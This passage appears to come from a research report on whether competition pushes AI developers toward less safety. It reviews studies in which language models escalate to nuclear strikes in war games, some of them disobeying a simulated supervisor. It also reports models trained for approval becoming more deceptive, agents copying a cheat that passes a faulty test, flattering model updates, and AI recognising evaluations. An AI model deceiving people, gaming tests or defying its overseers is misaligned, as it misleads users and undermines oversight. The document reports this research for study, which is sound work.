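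Much of this would happen without rivals, since a monopolist also wants to save money. Competition matters most when the harm is rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 adverts a day, and one in a million contains a false claim that costs the company $4 million. Checking every advert costs $3,000 a day and prevents an average loss of $4,000 a day, so a patient monopolist would pay for it. A rival that skips the checks can charge $3,000 a day less, and its first false claim will take nearly three years to appear on average. By then the company that checks its adverts may have lost its customers. Hendrycks presents the advertising story as speculative, and the arithmetic shows only that leaving adverts to an unchecked AI could be profitable.

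### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports that all five models in its simulation escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, in which some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

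Payne ran longer contests, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers through 21 crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident rule replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one.

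At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, in its fourth turn, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

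GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. This is weak evidence about hurried decisions, because the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for thought. The deadline also meant that defeat would soon be final for a losing player, which is the same reason the laggard gambles in Stafford and colleagues' model. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details.

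In the open-ended games, which had no deadlines, GPT-5.2 held back, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models by escalating further than they did. A government that chose its AI adviser by these results would pick the more aggressive model.

Jensen and colleagues found much less escalation than Payne when they asked models single questions instead of having them play games. They gave eight models 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation, varying which country had to decide, with five options from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear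 weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study. The single questions had no opponent to beat, but the models, scenarios and options also differed from Payne's, so the comparison cannot show that rivalry caused the escalation in the games.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came closer to isolating the effect of competition. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and at first set their own goals. They avoided war, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that an instruction to win is more dangerous than the model's own tendencies, and rivalry is a likely reason for a government to give such an instruction. However, the researchers ran each version only a few times. They also let players write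 their own moves, which could explain why their early games were calmer than Payne's.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) put more weight on the models' training data. Writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve but contains little about accepting defeat, so a model's training data on the subject will include many more arguments for escalating than for backing down. The two explanations are compatible, since an order to win could bring out a tendency that the model learned from these texts.

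The models' answers are also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt in a game with nine models, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommend a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine take part when the same decision is presented as a move in an academic game.

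None of this establishes that a crisis would be more dangerous with AI in charge than with people. Payne cites one comparison with human experts, from 2024, in which language models were significantly more aggressive in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that war games that rely on language models should not inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. That requirement would slow down a state hurrying to match its rival.

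### Training a system to win customers, votes and attention

Competition can also change a system's behaviour during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

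For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two drafts. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on the drafts and chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the draft that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, the model competed against its original version on new material. A separate AI grader checked both models' texts for deception and other problems.

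The table shows results for the second version of the training, with one model for each setting. A win rate of 50% would mean that the training had made no difference.

| Setting and model | Win rate against the original | Problem | Texts with the problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
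| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone even though the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from the reported 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the sales-trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

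The evidence is strongest for social media, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024, and the grader found almost the same numbers each time it repeated the check. The evidence for sales is much weaker. In two of three rounds of checks, the grader flagged exactly the same share of pitches, 2.54%, before and after training, so the whole 14% increase comes from the remaining round.

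Models that won more did not always deceive more. On social media, Llama's win rate rose to 52.4% while its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of personalities, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can make a model more deceptive, but how much depends on the model and on what the audience likes.

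El and Zou call the result a race to the bottom, but their experiment does not compare a market with rivals to one without them. The two competing drafts came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its AI in the same way. Rivalry makes it harder to refuse, because an honest seller loses customers to one that trains for persuasion. The simulated customers could not check a claim or return a product. Real customers can do both, and American law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so the pressure towards deception should be strongest where buyers discover the truth late or never.

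A supplier can sometimes impose a limit on all its customers at once. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, OpenAI blocked the job because it involved election content. They found no comparable limit on training for sales or social media.

### Whether competition selects for selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that if the most successful AI systems are the ones that get copied, AI systems could acquire harmful traits, such as deception, that their developers never wanted or trained for. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

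Natural selection does not require biology. It needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all of them:

- **Variation:** companies adapt AI agents to different tasks, with different goals and limits.
- **Retention:** developers build new versions from old ones, or imitate successful designs.
- **Differential fitness:** some versions spread more widely than others, for example because they are more accurate or harder to switch off.

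The Price equation describes how a trait spreads under these conditions. If copies keep the trait unchanged, the change in its average value *z* from one round of copying to the next is

Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W*,

where *w* is the number of copies that each version leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and Cov(*w*, *z*) measures how far versions with more of the trait leave more copies.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law and others tell them only not to get caught. Suppose 10% of agents have the weaker rule and it makes them slightly more profitable, so companies make 1.1 copies of each for every copy of a strict agent. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average number of copies is 1.01, so the share of agents with the weaker rule rises by about 0.9 percentage points in the first round. After 23 rounds it reaches about half,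 even if no company changes its mind about what is right.

Hendrycks argues that competition limits people's choice of which AI systems to copy. He is answering the objection that people can select the systems they want, just as dog breeders work with variation and inheritance and get the dogs they want. In his view, even if some developers build unselfish systems, others will take shortcuts, and their systems will crowd out the unselfish ones. As evidence from the history of AI, he contrasts IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which followed rules that people could inspect, with its more capable successors, which learned for themselves in ways that even their makers do not fully understand.

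In that history, developers gave up transparency for performance, but a developer without rivals might have done the same, because the newer methods worked far better. Opaque systems also aren't necessarily selfish. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, with or without intent, and says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even counts as selfish an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish systems will spread, but harder to conclude that they will deceive people or seize power.

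The reply is more convincing for traits that buyers cannot see or do not pay for. A company that discovers an agent is cheating it has no reason to copy that agent, but it may well copy one that cheats other people. The selection argument therefore depends, like the simple game of care and haste, on part of the harm falling on outsiders.

A common rule can also change which systems spread. If inspectors withdrew one in ten of the agents with the weaker rule in each round, companies would have 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of them left for every strict agent, and their share would slowly fall. Hendrycks accepts that regulation and cooperation could counteract selection, so his argument is a reason to create such rules.

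### How cheating spreads between AI agents

Lower standards can spread even faster when AI agents see one another's work, because no one has to build a new version. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents based on six leading commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

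In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model.

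Catching cheats did not always prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Even when a cheat was rejected, the agents could see code that passed the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, most agents cheated despite a warning.

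Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These agents were teammates, and none gained by beating another. The study therefore shows how lower standards spread, but it isn't evidence that rivalry causes them. To test whether it does, an experimenter would have to reward some agents for outperforming others and compare them with agents that had no such reward. Cheating could also spread this way between rival companies' agents only if they could see one another's work.

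The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid suggests that its training may partly explain this, which would support the objection that developers can still choose what their systems become. Whether they keep making that choice depends on whether customers prefer an agent that reports a broken test over one that appears to pass it.

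## Competition and safety in other industries

Competition gives companies a reason to take more care when customers reward it, and less care when customers don't. Researchers have measured both effects in industries much older than AI.

### Scientists racing to publish

A biologist who works out the structure of a protein gets less credit if another team publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested whether this pressure makes the work worse. They used data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on measures such as how sharp the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them.

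Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they estimated each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists were likely to cite the result. They based the estimate on facts available before the work began, such as the species and the number of earlier papers. Among 16,215 structures from universities and companies, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. High-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to have several teams working on them at once. Teams finished them two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

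Any extra difficulty in solving important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, because adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the gap by only a tenth. A better test uses 4,219 structures from structural-genomics groups, whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other teams, so they had less to gain from being first. Their work was about as good as other teams' on low-potential proteins but clearly better on high-potential ones, which they took slightly longer over instead of hurrying. The comparison suggests that competition made high-potential structures 0.4 standard deviations worse and cut more than four months from the time teams spent on them.

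Speed alone was not the problem. Structural-genomics groups took about seven months on average from collecting data to depositing a structure, while other teams took twenty, mostly because they usually wrote a paper first.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They randomly assigned some to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and the rest to imagine that this was very unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the second, but scored only 3.4% lower on a combined index of planned quality checks. Either most of the saved time came from other parts of the work, or the scientists were reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. A larger survey found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered, from ecology to optics.

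Racing also benefited other scientists, who could use the results sooner. Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from scratch, at around $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The harm from haste was therefore expensive but repairable, unlike the disasters in most models of an AI race.

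### Inspectors competing for drivers

In New York, private garages test cars' emissions for the state, which sets the price. Drivers want their cars to pass regardless of condition, and those whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A dishonest garage can help a car pass, for example by erasing its stored fault codes before the test.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages. On average, 93% of cars passed, and each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, which is equivalent to passing one in every hundred cars that should fail.

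Several findings suggest that cheating was the reason. Garages that tested only their own fleets, such as a police department's, did not have higher pass rates when more garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on pass rates for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. The effect was about four times as large at garages in their first year, which needed customers and could not attract them with lower prices.

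The average effect is small, but most New York drivers already had many garages to choose from. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. The data cover more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new company entered an area, the chance of passing at the existing company's stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many polluting cars as before.

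Most of this change happened when a monopolist got its first rival, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competitors, and also found almost no effect. If AI development followed the same pattern, removing one of several frontier developers would barely relieve the pressure on the others.

Air pollution rose by about 20% in areas with a new competitor. Stations also became more lenient about safety faults such as bad brakes, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. One possible reason is that drivers notice bad brakes themselves and repair them or drive more carefully, whereas they have little reason to repair a car that only pollutes other people's air. But accidents have many other causes, so the researchers could have missed a small increase.

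The inspectors resemble the outside auditors of AI companies more than the companies themselves. An auditor that competes for clients could lose them by finding too many problems. Barahona and colleagues recommend letting firms compete for the right to be an area's only inspector, and a regulator could similarly assign an auditor to each AI company instead of letting the company choose.

### Hospitals with fixed prices

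Competition between hospitals in England appears to have saved lives. Until 2006, local health authorities largely determined where patients went for planned treatment and negotiated prices with the hospitals. A reform then gave patients a choice of several hospitals, and the government set a fixed price for each treatment. Hospitals could no longer attract patients with lower prices, so they had to compete on quality.

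*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals that had many competitors with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. A 10% fall in market concentration, the degree to which a few hospitals dominate an area, reduced deaths after heart attacks by 2.46%, or about one fewer death per 300 patients. Spending did not rise, and the same comparison between two years before the reform found no effect. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) used a different method and also found that deaths fell faster where hospitals had more competition.

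People having a heart attack do not compare hospitals before they are treated. Researchers use deaths from heart attacks as a sign of how well a hospital is run, because the figures are hard to manipulate and depend heavily on prompt, correct treatment. Patients who need a planned operation can choose a hospital but know little about surgeons. Their family doctors know more, because they send many patients to the same hospitals and hear how the treatment went. Cooper and colleagues argue that this makes the doctors well-informed repeat customers on their patients' behalf.

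Yet the same reform seems to have made the results of some planned operations worse. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) measured how often patients returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days. For a hospital with an average number of rivals, the reform raised that rate by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements, from 5.72%, and by 0.30 percentage points after knee replacements, from 1.9%. It had no effect on the rate after heart bypass surgery.

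The likely reason is that hospitals lost more money on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass, by Moscelli and colleagues' rough calculation, so they had little reason to attract more of those patients. American evidence also suggests that payment matters. *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality* describes a study in which competition for patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, increased deaths from heart attacks, while competition for patients in private health plans reduced deaths. The researchers thought Medicare was paying the hospitals too little. According to the same overview, most well-designed studies find that competition improves results for patients.

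English hospitals also competed in the 1990s, when they could negotiate on price as well as quality. Cooper and colleagues report that more competition in that period was associated with more deaths from heart attacks, possibly because hospitals moved resources into shortening waiting times, which were easier to observe. Dafoe is similarly concerned that competition in AI may improve the performance customers notice while drawing effort away from preventing rarer dangers.

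### Airlines and nuclear power after deregulation

Airline accident rates continued to fall after the United States stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, although critics had feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance. This decline is only weak evidence that competition made flying safer, because aircraft and air traffic control were improving anyway, but it counts against the idea that competition made flying much more dangerous.

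Financial pressure may still have affected safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) covers 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly among the smaller airlines. Competition could therefore increase danger by reducing profits. But bad management could cause both losses and accidents, so the correlation does not show whether more competition would make an airline less safe if its management stayed the same.

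The government stopped controlling airline fares but kept its safety rules. An airline in a price war still had to meet federal standards for maintenance, crews and aircraft, and an inspector could ground its planes.

Nuclear power is a similar case. After several states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices instead of regulated ones. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety at these reactors did not get worse, and improved on some measures, compared with reactors that utilities kept. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the new owners had a commercial reason to prevent faults, and federal inspectors remained in place. Serious accidents are too rare to compare, so Hausman studied fairly minor incidents. Her findings are weaker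 evidence about precautions that matter only in a catastrophe and do nothing to keep a reactor running.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets the following July. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft but decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

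The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In its final form, MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

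A congressional investigation in 2020 named the pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo as one of the causes of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The timing of Boeing's decision to update an old design supports this, and the wish to match Airbus on cost helps explain why Boeing tried to avoid additional pilot training. Competition is a weaker explanation for the flight-control software's reliance on a single sensor. Boeing's engineers had misjudged how pilots would respond to a failure, and the regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Even without rivals, Boeing might have updated the 737, since that was cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Airbus was competing just as hard and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo.

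A single case can show how a rival's product leads a company, decision by decision, to take less care. But hurried projects that end well attract little attention, so a single case, like the Cold War accidents, cannot establish how often competition has this effect.

### Conditions that separate the cases

The table compares the main cases in which researchers measured the effect of competition.

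| Case | Who bears most of the harm | What brings a provider more business or credit | Price | Quality or safety under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein structures** | Later researchers | Publishing first | None | Lower |
| **Emissions tests** | People who breathe the air | Passing the car | Fixed | Lower |
| **Heart-attack care in England** | Patients | A good reputation with family doctors | Fixed | Higher |
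| **Hip and knee replacements in England** | Patients | A good reputation with family doctors | Fixed, probably below cost | Lower |
| **American airlines after 1978** | Passengers and crew | Low fares and convenient flights | Free | No clear decline |

Competition can lower quality even when quality is publicly measured. Every protein structure has public quality scores, but competition lowered them because most of the credit went to whoever published first. Publishing safety scores for AI models would help only if customers used them to choose a model.

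Fixed prices make companies compete harder on whatever else their customers want. Hospital patients mostly wanted better treatment, while customers at inspection stations wanted a dishonest pass. Even when customers want the right thing, a company gains from offering it only if the price covers the cost of serving the extra customers it attracts. AI companies set their own prices, and customers can compare prices far more easily than protection against rare disasters.

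How soon a failure becomes apparent also matters. A family doctor may hear about a botched operation within weeks and send the next patient elsewhere. Nobody can trace a case of asthma to a garage that passed a polluting car, so the garage loses no customers over it.

A regulator can stop competition from pushing safety below a certain level, but only if companies cannot fake compliance. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* describes a state that tightened its emissions limits, where more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating of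 this kind. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, so a safety standard based on test results could have the same weakness, even if no developer intended to cheat.

### Liability and reputation

Courts and customers can make a company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that a fatal crash reduced an airline's stock market value by about 1% on average, and found little evidence that passengers avoided the airline afterwards. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney reported a year later that share prices fell significantly when the airline was at fault but not when it wasn't. Investors therefore punished carelessness, but the average penalty was small compared with the harm, partly because insurers paid most of the compensation.

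By early 2020 Boeing estimated that the 737 MAX crisis would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than it could have saved by relying on a single sensor. The possibility of such a loss did not prevent the crashes, because it deters a company only if its managers expect the failure. The loss may do more to make other manufacturers careful, now that they have seen how much a failure can cost.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a careless release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though this would prevent ten times as much expected harm. Compulsory insurance could raise the company's expected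 loss, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion either.

Reputation has a different limit, because customers can punish only the failures they hear about and can blame on a particular company. If criminals use an AI model to write a fraudulent message, the victim will rarely know which company's model wrote it.

### Has competition made AI models better behaved?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has improved safety in AI. Rinehart claims that the pressure to release new models also gave companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which help make a model behave as intended.

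Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which puts a model through realistic conversations designed to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A second model then scores the results. Rinehart reports that these scores improved greatly during 2025, even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, but xAI did not.

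The improvement is good evidence that competition did not prevent progress on alignment. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the progress, because it comes only from comparing earlier models with later ones, as with the fall in airline accidents after 1978. Hill and Stein could compare scientists who raced with those who had less reason to, but every frontier developer has rivals. xAI, the exception, competes with the same companies, so competition alone cannot be enough to produce better behaviour.

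Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that researchers finally have "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number they can work to improve. Such a metric is useful, but developers who work towards a particular test may improve the score more than the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

Rinehart does not explain in detail why pressure to release models should lead to better alignment. One plausible reason is that customers prefer models that do what they ask. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files or makes a broken program appear to work, the customer will probably notice soon and may switch to a competitor. Competition should reduce such faults, just as it seems to have improved heart-attack care. It may also reduce some harm to outsiders, since a bank that has to compensate people misled by its chatbot has a reason to buy a more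 reliable one.

But customers do not always want a model that is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong, but the company released the update because people who tried it seemed to like it. After public complaints, OpenAI withdrew it within days. User feedback had helped cause the problem, but the flattery was obvious enough that feedback also helped end it. A subtler version might have stayed in use. Similarly, the models that El and Zou trained to win approval sometimes became more deceptive.

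Competition gives developers much less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will prefer a model that provides it, just as the owner of a polluting car will prefer an inspector who passes the car. Few customers want to attack anyone, but strict safeguards also block some harmless requests, so a developer that adopts them can lose honest customers too.

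Customers may also learn of some failures too late to influence them. A model could behave well in everyday use and still sabotage important work in rare situations, and customers would have no reason to leave until it did. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that society has to search for safety by trying things and correcting mistakes. Aviation is a good example, because investigators study each crash and the industry changes its practices. The approach depends on mistakes becoming visible early and leaving people able to correct them. Rinehart accepts that nothing guarantees continued progress as models become much more capable, but argues that stopping would also lose the knowledge needed to manage the danger.

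Researchers could test how much of the improvement is due to competition by scoring each kind of bad behaviour separately. If competition for customers is the main cause, models should improve most on faults that users notice and dislike, such as false reports about finished work, and least on helping users harm others or on sabotage that users would not detect. Equal improvement on all kinds would point to other causes, such as developers' own concern about safety, better research methods or the threat of regulation.

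## Experiments in which people and AI models play the race

Every frontier developer has rivals, so researchers can't observe how careful a developer would be without them. In an experiment, they can control who competes and the consequences of each choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the formal models of an AI race into a game that people played for money.

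### The rules and the temptation

The researchers recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each person to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points than Safe that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

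Unsafe moves also created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The researchers calculated this risk by multiplying the share of a player's moves that were Unsafe by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback.

In a five-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, A and B tie if both play Safe throughout, and each gets 50 points plus 1 point per round, or 55. If only A plays Unsafe, and only once, A wins by half a step and gets 100 points plus 2.4 + 4 = 6.4 from the rounds, or 106.4. A's setback risk is 60% × 1/5 = 12%, which reduces this to 93.6 on average. B gets only 0.6 + 4 = 4.6. If B also plays Unsafe once, they tie with 56 points each, but the 12% risk reduces this to 49.3 on average.

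| | B always plays Safe | B plays Unsafe once |
|---|---|---|
| **A always plays Safe** | 55, 55 | 4.6, 93.6 |
| **A plays Unsafe once** | 93.6, 4.6 | 49.3, 49.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A player gains from making one Unsafe move, whatever the rival does, but both players lose almost 6 points if both make it. If they keep matching each other until every move is Unsafe, each has 60 points and a 60% chance of losing them, which gives an expected score of 24.

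The incentives differ between the three groups. With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always play Unsafe do slightly better than two who always play Safe, expecting 61.2 points each over a race of average length compared with 59. With a maximum of 90%, a player can do better by losing, because the loser cannot suffer a setback. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe for five rounds, a player who does the same expects 6 points, while one who plays Safe once loses the race but is certain to get 8.6.

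### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, the 338 players in the analysis chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

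The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of players, but not in regressions that account for paired players influencing each other. The groups also took part in different months, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. The effect of a much lower risk is therefore also uncertain.

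The study's other findings come from exploratory analysis done after its predictions had failed, so they are better treated as hypotheses for a new experiment. The clearest is that players were more likely to play Unsafe after a rival had done so. In the fullest regression, for a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level with the rival, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.83 times as high if the rival's last move was Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance after an Unsafe move would be about 65%.

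The type of regression that the researchers preregistered gives a weaker result. Its coefficient of 0.282 multiplies the odds by 1.33 and narrowly misses statistical significance. That regression gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, so part of the larger estimate may come from pairs that took more risks throughout. But it could also understate the influence, because two players who keep provoking each other raise their pair's general level.

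The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had last played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by 26%, which was barely statistically significant. When both had last played Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a slight increase in those odds. A regression that estimates one effect of position for all situations finds no clear effect. It could be missing a real one, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who take risks anyway.

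Players may also copy a rival's Unsafe move for reasons that have little to do with the race. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often copy their partner's last move in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where nobody is trying to finish first.

To interpret the results, the researchers built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays Safe, and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Simulated players tend to imitate those who earn more, and sometimes switch strategies at random. If imitation follows earnings closely, constant Unsafe play wins at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an Unsafe start wins at 60%, and copying after a Safe start wins at 90%. Constant Safe play never lasts, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat it.

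In that version, Unsafe play drops from nearly every move at 60% to almost none at 90%, whereas real players hardly changed their play. To match the real players, the researchers had to make imitation so unreliable that a simulated player copies someone earning 50 points more only 62% of the time. The model then reproduces the averages, but mostly because of the added noise. None of its strategies depends on who is ahead, so it cannot support the claim about falling behind.

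A larger gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that every player had a rival, so the experiment did not measure whether competition makes people less careful. The players may have chosen Unsafe to win the prize, to collect the extra 1.4 points, or because they enjoyed gambling with a small sum. A setback also took money only from the player who had caused it, and the loser was safe from it, whereas a disaster in most formal models of an AI race harms everyone. The game is therefore closer to a company gambling with its own product than to one endangering the public.

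### Language models in the same game

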